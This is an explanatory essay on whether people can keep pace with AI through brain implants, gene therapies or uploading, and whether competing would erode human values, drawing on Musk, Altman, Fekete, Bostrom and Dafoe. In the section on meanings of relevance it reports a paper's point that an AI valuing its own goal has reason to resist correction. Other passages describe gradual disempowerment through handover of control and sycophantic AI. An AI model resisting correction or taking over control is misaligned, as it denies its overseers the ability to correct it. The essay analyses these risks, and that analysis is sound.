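# Can humans stay relevant by enhancing themselves, or would competing with AI erode human values?

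## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetic changes, implants or other technology to raise a person's mental or physical abilities above their healthy level. Philosophers and doctors have long debated it in cases such as doping in sport, cosmetic surgery and gene editing. Progress in AI has added a new reason to want it. If machines come to think better than people, people who want to stay relevant may have to improve their own minds.

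*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that machines would redesign themselves ever more quickly until "unenhanced human intelligence" could no longer follow technical progress. In Edge's *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider describes the popular idea, which she distrusts, that people should "merge with AI" to keep up with it and escape both unemployment and hostile superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

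Some critics reply that people could never keep up with AI, even with enhancement. Others fear that people could, but only by sacrificing the things that made keeping up worthwhile. For example, someone who gives up sleep, friends and second thoughts to get more done may keep their job but no longer have the life it was meant to support.

### Enhancement, implants and uploads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that "enhancement" in the ethics literature usually means biomedical changes that take a body or mind past what health requires. The same operation can be treatment for one person and enhancement for another, as when surgery strengthens the ankle of an injured cyclist or of a healthy one who wants to win. Developers of even very strange enhancements will therefore nearly always find some patient who needs the product, and can test and sell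 it as medicine. Enhancements also involve trade-offs, because they improve particular traits rather than whole persons. A longer life may bring a longer period of frailty, and a drug that made people more altruistic might leave them worse at looking after themselves.

Two technologies often come up when people talk about matching AI. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes one. A robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain, an implant in the skull records the activity, and software turns intended movements into commands for a computer. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported in November that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work. US regulators had just approved its first pivotal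 trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. The implant is not an enhancement yet, because it gives paralysed people another way to work a computer, which healthy people can already do with their hands.

An upload is a hypothetical working copy of a human mind run on a computer. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the goal of this research, known as whole brain emulation, as a computer model whose internal causes and effects match those of a brain, down to some chosen level of detail. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. No method has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, hundreds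 of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, and researchers expect a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Even a perfect copy might not be what people want, because the process could copy a mind while the original person dies, as Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at the institute, warns.

### The dilemma in four steps

The fear that competing with AI would destroy what people hoped to protect rests on a chain of four claims.

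1. AI overtakes people at paid work and at strategic work, such as research, diplomacy and war.
2. People enhance themselves to keep up.
3. The upgrades that win are those that best serve competition, whatever else they do to their users.
4. People trade away what they valued.

Anyone who accepts all four must either stay as they are and lose influence, or compete and lose the values that influence was meant to serve. The main positions in the debate differ largely in which of the four they reject.

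The first claim looks strong in the long run. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds that biological human labour will be wildly uncompetitive once technology has gone as far as it can, and he is dismissive of the reply that everyone will still want human priests and poets. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a bargaining model in which several AIs compete to work with people, who can work with only one. The winner has productivity κ and the others have κθ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Competition can raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ, which is the whole value of what people contribute. People can therefore get up to 60 per cent if the losers are 40 per cent as productive as the winner, but at most 1 per cent if the losers are 99 per cent as productive. Adding more AIs does not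 prevent this decline, because competition only affects how much of the value of their help people receive, and that value falls as AI stops depending on them.

Those who see AI as a tool, not a rival, deny this first step. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive, even sycophantic, and gives them no drive to dominate. That may be right about motives, but AI can replace workers without any such drive. Usefulness may not be enough to protect people either. In the ecological model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection can favour AIs that still benefit people in some ways, but not enough to prevent human decline.

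The second claim has two kinds of opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt AI development, answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with a flat no in the online supplement to their 2025 book. They still favour making people smarter, in the hope that smarter people would find a way out of the danger. Others argue that people don't need to keep up, because values can outlive human labour and AI workers could pursue human ends while the humans rest.

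The third claim rests on the pressure that competition puts on those who hold back. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that once a group gains an advantage, the rest must either adopt its methods or lose their resources to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a similar statement by MacInnes and colleagues, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". One upgrade isn't enough, because rivals improve too and each must keep improving to hold its place. This is known as the Red Queen effect, and Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, calls it an "enhanced rat race". Under a harsher principle from ecology, competitive exclusion, two populations that depend on the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Supporters of coordinated restraint reject the third claim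 because they think enforced rules can change which upgrades win.

People who favour enhancing to keep up mostly deny the fourth. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) describes a woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Hughes, a long-standing advocate of enhancement, expects upgrades to arrive gradually, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund, and so to leave people in their existing relationships and institutions. This picture fits a patient, but it less obviously fits a competitor, who may have to choose between those relationships and matching a rival's output.

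That leaves the position that competing costs people their values, which accepts the whole chain.

### Three meanings of staying relevant

Much of the disagreement over the second step comes from the word "relevant", which can mean at least three things. Carlsmith distinguishes them with the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are the ones being cared for. The children matter even though they guard nothing and give no orders.

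One person often fills all three places. Most workers do the work themselves, for their own reasons, and partly for their own good. AI could separate the three, and people could then lose one kind of relevance while keeping another.

Even if people lose the first kind and no employer has any use for them, their values could still direct events through AI systems that work on their behalf. This depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts on the goals and interests of the people it affects. Carlsmith sketches the usual version of this idea, in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, fights wars and gives its owner the proceeds to spend. Carlsmith finds the picture alien and doubts that values separate so neatly from the work that serves them, but thinks it has enough truth to show that people's values can stay competitive even if their labor doesn't.

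People could also end up in the children's place, safe and provided for but with no say in anything. *The human biological advantage over AI* asks whether our only hope is to build in protections so that AI keeps some "residual compassion" for us. That would be enough for some people, but others would consider it a defeat because, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out, people may value control (the ability to correct an AI) as well as resources. The paper also points out that an AI that values its own goal has a reason to resist correction. A generous income from such a system would not prove that human values still directed it.

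Enhancement would most directly help people keep the first kind of relevance. Its supporters usually want the other two as well, and hope that people who can still do the work will also keep their say in decisions.

### What value erosion means

Suppose a shopkeeper closes on Sundays to be with family, and a rival starts opening that day. The shopkeeper can open too or lose customers. If both open on Sundays, both may lose something they cared about while selling roughly as much as before.

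Value erosion is the loss of things people care about because those who give them up compete better. The term comes from *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), which begins with a narrower and more familiar risk, that developers racing to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety. (In a recent model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, strong competition can make such a race riskier.) Dafoe then extends the argument to other values that can slow a competitor down. Where competition is intense, "a tradeoff between any human value and competitive performance" gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. The essay's present-day examples of such values are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

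The definition applies only where there is a trade-off, and often there is none. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the danger of erosion seriously, but it also credits competition with much of human progress, since competition has made products cheaper and favoured truer ideas in science. A value is in danger when holding it becomes a net disadvantage, and whether it is one can change from one century to the next.

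The erosion of human values is different from extinction. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) contrasts a world that ends in sudden catastrophe with one that ends gradually while its economy flourishes. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, and so nobody benefits from it. In a milder version, "eudaemonic agents", Bostrom's term for beings that remain conscious and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake, might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because of everything the lost resources could have supported.

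It is harder to distinguish erosion from a culture changing its values by choice. People often revise their values, sometimes for good reasons, and a society that drops a custom after debating it has not suffered erosion. A rough test is whether people would still give something up if their rivals weren't forcing them to. The shopkeeper would not give up free Sundays. But the shopkeeper's grandchildren, who have never had a free Sunday, may see nothing to miss. Enhancement could compress that change into a single lifetime by altering the preferences a person would use to judge it, so the test works best before enhancement. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) treats how we can even think about the choice to enhance radically as an open problem.

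A single AI seizing power would be a third kind of event, with a culprit and probably a date, whereas erosion can happen without either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how people might voluntarily hand over influence to more competent AI systems, a little at a time, until these choices together leave them without control. In his chapter "AI Governance" in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe writes that a gradual loss gives people longer to notice it and agree on a response, but that they may also fail to pay attention until the new values are entrenched.

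### The values at stake

Writers on the subject give overlapping lists of what people stand to lose. Carlsmith names consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering and adequate reflection on what is good. Bostrom lists things people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, friendship, parenting, dancing and sport. People could also lose self-direction. One of Bostrom's imagined uploads sees no need to make decisions about its personal life when a certified "executive-module" can scan its goals and manage its affairs.

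In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) thinks most people would consider at least some human universals worth keeping, though they would disagree about which ones. Sotala compares the pressure on these traits to the pressure that produced "Spiegelman's monster", a strand of RNA that outcompeted the original in a test tube by losing whatever it did not need to copy itself. As technology loosens the constraints that made a trait necessary, people are tempted to give up the trait, and those who keep it must compete with those who don't.

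The disagreement extends to the human body. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, provided that it is conscious and its welfare matters. The neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose argument Hughes recounts, goes further and holds that our values depend on what we are, so we have no reason to want capacities that would turn us into something else. An uploaded mind that still loved its friends and laughed at their jokes might have lost nothing by Bostrom's standard, but by Agar's it would have given up too much even before it began competing with AI.

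## The case for keeping up by enhancement

Several of the people who most want to merge with AI are also building it. Elon Musk runs an AI lab as well as Neuralink. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, a company that hopes to link ordinary people's brains to computers without major surgery. Alexandr Wang leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent AI. He wants to delay having children until an implant can augment their intelligence, according to *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026).

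Supporters of enhancement have several reasons for it, which they often mix together. Someone might believe that a faster link to AI would make people more capable without believing it would make AI safer. Another supporter might expect enhanced descendants to carry human values into the future without expecting enhancement to save jobs.

### The slow link between brain and machine

Musk's argument starts with how slowly people type. He estimates that a person at a keyboard communicates at about 10 bits per second (a bit is a single yes or no), while a computer manages a trillion, according to Teslarati. At those rates, a person would need about 3,000 years to type what the computer sends in one second. Musk expects AI to get "bored" waiting for people to finish, and told an interviewer that "It's like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024).

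The argument has four premises.

1. AI will greatly exceed what people can do with their unaided minds.
2. What people can do with AI depends on how fast they can exchange information with it.
3. A device in or near the brain can make the exchange much faster.
4. Once the exchange is fast enough, the AI is part of the person.

If all four premises are true, nobody has to outthink AI, because its abilities will be human abilities. Musk stated the last premise most clearly in 2017. The Question Concerning Technology (2017), a blog critical of the idea, quotes him as expecting that with a tight enough link, AI "wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you". Using AI would then feel much like ordinary thinking.

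Ray Kurzweil has held a similar view for decades. In 2005, he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get tiny particles into the brain through the nose and use them to read and stimulate neurons. The company is still experimenting on mice. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he called smartphones a barrier that slows people's access to AI and said that he "ultimately" wants to merge them with the brain.

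Merge Labs also hopes to increase the bandwidth of brain-computer interfaces, and the share of the brain they reach, by several orders of magnitude, according to a company post quoted by Tom's Hardware. It has raised $252 million, some of it from OpenAI. Like Neuralink, it plans to begin with patients. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, co-founder Sumner Norman says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so devices that restore lost abilities will eventually give people new ones.

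On this argument, merging with AI would offer the most to people who want to keep working. Someone who can't compete with AI today might be employable again if they were partly AI. A person who *was* the AI would presumably also decide what it did. Musk has said that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

Most of the engineering effort goes into the third premise, but the argument depends more on the second and fourth. The second holds only if the link is the slow part, and often the slow part is the brain. A student struggling with a difficult proof wouldn't understand it any sooner if the pages arrived a million times faster. Musk's figures compare how quickly people and computers can send data, so they are little evidence of how quickly either can understand it.

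The fourth premise is a claim about what counts as part of a person. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, explain the usual distinction between an enhancement, which changes how someone's own mind or body functions, and a useful tool, which does not. A calculator does arithmetic for us without making us better at it. On this view, even a calculator wired into the brain could still be only a tool. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that things outside the head can be part of a mind if they play the right role in it. Musk's argument depends on something like their view applying to a system that does nearly all of the thinking. Erler and Müller also observe that the details of how people would merge with AI remain much less clear than the reasons for wanting to.

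Musk's aim has not changed, but the timetable may have. In 2024 he wanted thousands of people to use the implants for years, to show that the risks were low, before Neuralink considered augmenting healthy people. The company now hopes to put implants in healthy people by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. It has had so few participants so far that it would struggle to gather years of data from thousands of users by then.

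### Understanding enough to decide

In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces published in October, Pugnet (2026) also writes of a "bandwidth problem", but means something broader than typing speed. Pugnet argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to direct, understand and govern it, and that people are still trying to steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet believes people have only a short time to set the terms of their integration with AI before they permanently lose their say in what happens.

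Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, makes the argument more carefully. Fekete is chief science officer of brain.space, a company that measures and models brain activity, and uses "neuroscaping" to mean deliberately shaping that activity towards a chosen goal. Neuroscaping includes familiar treatments, such as antidepressants, but could one day produce new kinds of experience and much greater intelligence.

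Fekete thinks AI makes the matter urgent because it is so tempting to delegate. Getting a result is easier than learning how to produce it, and as machines improve, people may even let them decide which results are worth pursuing. Much of a mathematician's purpose in working on a proof lies in the struggle itself. Someone who delegates everything could end up surrounded by wonderful achievements that they could neither have produced nor fully appreciate.

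This is partly an argument against Musk's. Fekete writes that "better access to another intelligence does not, by itself, extend our own", so a fast connection to AI would not be enough. The brain itself would have to improve, perhaps by growing new connections or taking in additional neurons. Fekete considers the larger skull and stronger neck that a bigger brain might require. Fekete hopes that people who learn better will find better ways to improve their learning, so that human ability compounds as machine ability does, but admits that this is far beyond what is possible today.

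Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, makes a milder version of the case. He told Core Memory that a device that helps people imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself because it makes this technology meaningful to us". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.) Blania seems less worried that people will lose control than that they will have an impressive technology that means nothing to them.

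If the agency argument is right, enhancement could preserve people's say over events even if nobody had a job. A retired bridge engineer, for example, can still judge whether a new bridge is worth building.

The argument depends most on the premise that people can't decide what AI should be used for unless they understand what it does. But a patient who wants to walk again can choose that goal and leave the method to a surgeon whose work she doesn't understand. Those who think human values can outlast human labour rely on this kind of delegation.

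Fekete asks what authority a toddler has to judge which adult lives are worth living. No amount of explanation would convey to the toddler what it is like to raise a family or pursue a difficult career. Fekete argues that people today likewise can't define a good life for the radically enhanced. The comparison also supports the agency argument for enhancement. If AI makes possible kinds of knowledge or experience that unenhanced people can't appreciate, unenhanced people would choose among them as a toddler would choose a profession, and a good guardian would not let them make that choice.

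People don't need larger brains, though, to have a view on many important choices, such as who should receive the income from AI or whether it should fight their wars. They may need honest explanations and enough time. Fekete also accepts that an AI assistant designed to make its users think for themselves can preserve or improve their skills, which would be much cheaper than surgery. The agency argument is strongest for choices about the far future and weaker for those people face now.

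### A merged system with human motives

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman's main reason for merging with AI is to avoid conflict. He reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one of them can be. If people and AI merge, they become one team whose members can all care about each other's welfare. He calls this "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he sees is that humans fade away after serving as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

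Musk made a similar case under oath in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He told the court that if people could achieve that symbiosis, they could achieve an AI that was better for humanity.

Neither of them explains in much detail why a merged system would have human motives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes closer in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He expects that somebody will eventually build superintelligent AI unless a very powerful world government prevents it, and that people using only their hands and ordinary tools could not compete with it. So he wants people to work much more closely with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps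 later through uploading. He argues that if a person takes part in each step of a decision, there is less reason to let the AI do the high-level planning by itself, and so less chance that it will act against human values.

Pugnet's *Phase Lock* offers another mechanism, "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions directly to the machine, whereas "alignment-by-control" constrains AI from outside. Brain recordings would let developers train AI on what people actually want and value, which it now has to infer from what they write and make. The brain could also serve as a model for designing safer AI.

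Only some of these proposals require people to keep up. Developers could train an AI on recordings from a few thousand volunteers while everyone else stayed as they were. Training AI this way may be a good reason to build brain-computer interfaces, but it would not make anyone more competitive. Buterin's proposal does require people to keep up, because a person who takes part in each decision must be fast enough not to ruin it. Otherwise, there will be a constant temptation to leave the person out.

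If the safety argument succeeds, AI will continue to pursue human ends and look after people, whether or not they can do useful work. The argument depends most on the premise that the human part of the system influences the machine. Altman's examples suggest that the machine could instead influence the human. He wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that "our phones control us", that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet. In each case the software was changing what the person wanted. A system like this could end up with a single set of motives that might not be the human ones.

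Somebody also has to choose the goal of a device in the brain. Fekete points out that when a person asks to be less anxious, engineers must turn the request into a target that a machine can recognise, and a company may prefer a treatment that keeps customers coming back to one that leaves them content to stop.

Even a merged system that kept its owner's motives would be only as safe as its owner. Fekete accepts that nothing in the method "favors the saint over the monster", and that some people might use it to become immune to remorse or better at deceiving others. Buterin's answer is a wider programme he calls defensive acceleration, which favours technologies that protect people over those that help attackers and aims to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

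Altman now speaks more gently about this. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as writing in May that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres, a critic, thinks Altman is trying to calm the public while not expecting humanity to exist in its current form for long. It's hard to know how much Altman's view has changed. He no longer writes of people designing their own descendants when he addresses worried workers, but he helped found Merge Labs, a company named after the merge. *Investing in Merge Labs* (OpenAI, 2026) gives its long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" to increase human ability, agency and experience.

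### Human nature was never fixed

Many people first object that enhanced people would no longer be human. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, reply that changing what humans are has always been part of being human.

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces this idea to the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola. In Pico's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), the creator tells man that he has no ready-made form and is "the free and proud shaper of your own being". Later thinkers gave the idea scientific support. In the eighteenth century, the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie described people as collections of springs. Bostrom notes that if people are matter that obeys ordinary physical laws, we should in principle be able to alter human nature as we alter the rest of the world. After Darwin, it became easier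 to see present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution rather than its endpoint. In 1957, the biologist Julian Huxley wrote of a new belief called transhumanism, which he defined as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

Supporters of enhancement argue from this history that change alone is no loss. They say that love, curiosity, humour and other things people value in human life do not depend on keeping today's brain exactly as it is, so enhanced descendants could inherit them. Fekete adds that the average human mind is an outcome of evolution and not "a standard of what a mind ought to be". Disgust is also a poor guide. Bostrom quotes the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1923 that practically every biological invention seems indecent and unnatural to people who have never heard of it.

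This would secure a different kind of relevance from the kind the other arguments describe. Human values would continue to direct events, but the people who held them might be our descendants, with minds very unlike ours. It would not necessarily help anyone now alive to keep a job or a vote. Some parents are content for their children to run things differently, but Agar and others would not extend that attitude to an upload.

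The argument for enhancement assumes that people will keep what they value as they change. The claim that human nature was never fixed doesn't support this assumption, because it shows only that people can change. Pico recognized that they could change for the worse. In his account, the creator also tells man that he can "descend to the lower, brutish forms of life".

Transhumanists usually rely on freedom to prevent this. Bostrom's history describes how crimes such as the eugenics programmes of the twentieth century, under which American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people, discredited the idea of improving the world by a centrally imposed plan. Transhumanism instead emphasises individual liberty, so that people who choose their own enhancements can refuse any that would make them lose what they love. But this protects people only if they are free to refuse, and those who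 have to compete may have little of that freedom. Bostrom also saw this danger, and warned of a rich society in which nobody is conscious. He thinks enhanced descendants could carry on human values, but not that they necessarily will.

### Enhancement alone, or with other measures

Hardly any of these people say that enhancement would be enough. Musk comes closest, but he says only that a fast interface "maybe" solves the problem of control. Altman ended his 2017 essay by calling for worldwide coordination to prepare for the merge, since he thought progress towards it probably could not be stopped. Buterin treats closer links between people and AI as one part of a large programme of defences. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI, predicts that people will need many breakthroughs to keep their grasp on the world, including the fusion of people and machines.

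Pugnet goes further, claiming that external control of AI may work for the next few years but "only integration will last". That makes integration necessary, though not sufficient, and *Phase Lock* describes brain-computer interfaces as one of the primary ways to align AI with people. Kurzweil told the audience at Subsense that the whole point of humans was to "expand who we are". He doesn't present merging with AI as a defence, and would presumably want to do it even if AI posed no threat.

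Fekete concludes more tentatively that people might have to pursue neuroscaping despite their misgivings, if enlarging their own capacities turns out to be the only way to benefit from AI while remaining free to decide what it is for. Without neuroscaping, Fekete thinks, people may either be at the mercy of powers they can't understand or be forced to stop developing them. Those who want to slow AI down while making people smarter don't think stopping would be so bad.

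Fekete is also frank about the risks. If rivals can buy concentration, emotional resilience or extraordinary persuasiveness, anyone who declines will be at a disadvantage at school, at work and in politics. The rich would probably get these enhancements first and could use them to become richer and buy better ones. Enhanced people might also gain more influence over who else was allowed to enhance themselves. Fekete doesn't think this is inevitable, since wider access could narrow the gaps. But Fekete accepts that competition could turn the freedom to enhance into "a costly freedom to refuse".

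Fekete proposes that society develop enhancements and make them widely available, but not require any adult to use them. Wide access would help people who want to enhance and can't afford it, but it wouldn't help those who would rather not enhance. It might make things worse for them, because the more of their rivals enhanced, the more they would lose by refusing.

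## The case that competing would cost people their values

Someone who refuses an enhancement today might lose a promotion or an election. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom asks what would happen if that pressure continued for a very long time in a world where people could copy and edit minds. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has produced ever more complex and worthwhile forms of life, we can trust it to keep doing so. He thinks nobody has good grounds for that confidence, though he doesn't predict that evolution will go wrong. He describes two ways in which a civilisation could keep getting richer and cleverer while losing everything that made it worth having.

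### Minds that outsource themselves

In the first scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect one person's modules to another's. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more, and a market for them develops. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module when it needs one has no reason to maintain its own. It then rents language, and eventually the ability to make decisions about its own life.

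No single step in outsourcing mental work to modules looks like much of a loss, since most of us already leave long division to a calculator. Uploads could choose to keep thinking for themselves, but Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient than uploads that outsource everything, and over time they lose out to them. Eventually, the modules may trade with one another with no complete mind left to benefit.

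It isn't clear whether such a world would contain consciousness. Bostrom argues that it might not, by comparing it with companies and states. These do complicated things, but we don't usually suppose that a company feels anything beyond what its employees feel. A network of modules could also do complicated things, but with no one in it to feel anything.

The scenario also assumes that minds work better when split into separate modules. But if a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit a particular decision-maker, the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds evolved without any way to copy skills or send large amounts of data between brains, so their design may not be the best one when those things are possible.

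The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about copied minds, is more sceptical. When a reader suggested on Econlib (2016) that engineers would keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness, Hanson replied that we know of no "self-awareness" part that one could cut out of a brain while leaving the rest working. This is a good answer about the first copies, whose makers would barely understand what they were copying, but a weaker one about a process that might go on for centuries.

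### Why present comfort may be temporary

In the second scenario, everyone stays conscious but has nothing to enjoy. The most competitive way to live might be endless, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Workers who still had time for music or friends would lose out to those who didn't.

Bostrom argues that the past two centuries are unusual, so the general improvement in living conditions over that time does not make this prospect far-fetched. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and lately it has done so because people have far fewer children than they could support. If people wanted above all to leave as many descendants as possible, men would be queueing to donate to sperm banks. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist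 and have not yet adapted to the current ones.

If technology and society stood still for long enough, Bostrom expects people would come to want more children or to dislike contraception, and that culture might bring this about faster than genes. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, give some idea of what this might look like. In the data he cites, they averaged nine children per woman.

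Biology also slows population growth, because a child takes about a decade and a half to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult with all the original's skills. If the number of uploads doubled every week, one upload would become a billion in 30 weeks, whereas the world economy now takes about 15 years to double. Expanding into space couldn't keep up with this growth, because even at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow roughly with the square of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on, and any government that promised each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

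Most people probably wouldn't want to copy themselves a billion times, but Bostrom's argument works even if only a few would. Their copies would share the inclination, so after 30 weeks nearly everyone would be a copy of one of them.

Our long record of progress is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can think about its history. Anyone who did would live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on billions of years of apparent success. So we can't infer from our own success whether success was likely. And even if progress used to be reliable, it may have depended on slow reproduction and on minds that nobody could edit.

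### Could art and play survive as display?

Evolution also gave us dancing, jokes and poetry, so perhaps these help people compete. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal of fitness. Only a fit bird can survive with such a burden, so a peahen that prefers large tails gets a fit mate. Much human art and sport may likewise be hard-to-fake evidence of wit, health or wealth. If so, competition might preserve art and sport.

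Bostrom doubts we can rely on this. Many of nature's displays serve to attract a mate, and uploads could reproduce without one. They might also find more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already give more weight to a bank statement than to an expensive watch, and if an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly, the upload wouldn't need to write a sonnet to prove it was clever. Some displays also aren't worth keeping, because a display has to use up resources to be convincing but doesn't have to be beautiful. Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

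Most people who dance aren't doing it for display, and would keep dancing as long as they could afford to. Whether dancing is useful as display matters most if incomes fall so low that people can afford only what helps them compete.

### Dying out and losing ground

People who keep their leisure could lose in two ways to those who give it up. They could run out of resources and die out, as a species may when a rival eats its food. Or they could survive, and even prosper, while their share of the world's wealth shrank.

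A small difference in growth is enough to produce the second outcome. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One gives up its leisure and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other keeps its leisure and grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, the group that kept its leisure would own less than 1 per cent of the total, though it would be about 20,000 times richer than when it started.

It is hard to feel very sorry for that group. Bostrom still counts its shrinking share as a disaster, but he accepts that this depends on where the hard workers' wealth came from. Robots without feelings could own a growing share of the world and still leave conscious beings better off, if the robots created more wealth than they took.

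Owning a small share is also risky. Property is only as safe as the laws that protect it, and a much more powerful group could ignore those laws or get them changed. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan calculates the risk for Hanson's copied minds, which would run so fast that they would live through thousands of years, or about a hundred generations, in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance of seizure in a single human year would be around 40 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each generation decides afresh, when a long tradition of respecting property might make seizure less likely. Even so, human owners would need the law to survive about a hundred generations of copied minds every year.

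Bostrom doubts that people who care about the distant future would pay enough to protect some of it for beings that still enjoy life. A million people might all want such beings to exist, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. Their descendants might also stop caring. Partly for these reasons, he thinks the remedy would have to be global coordination.

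Open conflict between the two groups might not eliminate the leisured one, though. Unlike competing plants, people can form alliances. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Some of those who still valued leisure could then join the winning side in return for permanent protection. He considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach a peace that people could have agreed on earlier.

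### When competition rewards a value

The same argument works without uploads. Dafoe, citing both Bostrom and Hanson, gives a general version in which the competitors could be companies, countries or AI systems, and none of them has to want the result. Dafoe compares such risks to the harms of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl and climate change, though neither is easy to blame on any one person or group.

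Competition often rewards the things we value, as when buyers pay for safer cars, so Dafoe can't assume that a given value makes it harder to win.

Markets protect a value best when buyers benefit from it, can tell whether a product has it, and can go elsewhere if it doesn't. Safety in family cars meets these conditions fairly well. Airline passengers also pay for their own safety, but not for the sleep of people who live under the flight path. Similarly, an AI company's customers may insist on a system that works well for them, but most of the people harmed by a worldwide accident would not be its customers.

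Customers rarely see how a service affects a worker's private life, just as airline passengers rarely see how their flight affects the sleep of people living under its path. Someone who pays for a translation rarely knows whether the translator saw her children that week. Her employer has some reason to care, since exhausted people make mistakes and resign, but only as far as her rest benefits the business. If a drug let her work well without sleep, her employer would have little commercial reason to let her go home.

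The pressure also depends on how close the contest is, and it is greatest when rivals are nearly level and a little extra effort could decide who wins. A company with a huge lead can be generous without falling behind, and one with no chance of catching up gains nothing by making its staff miserable.

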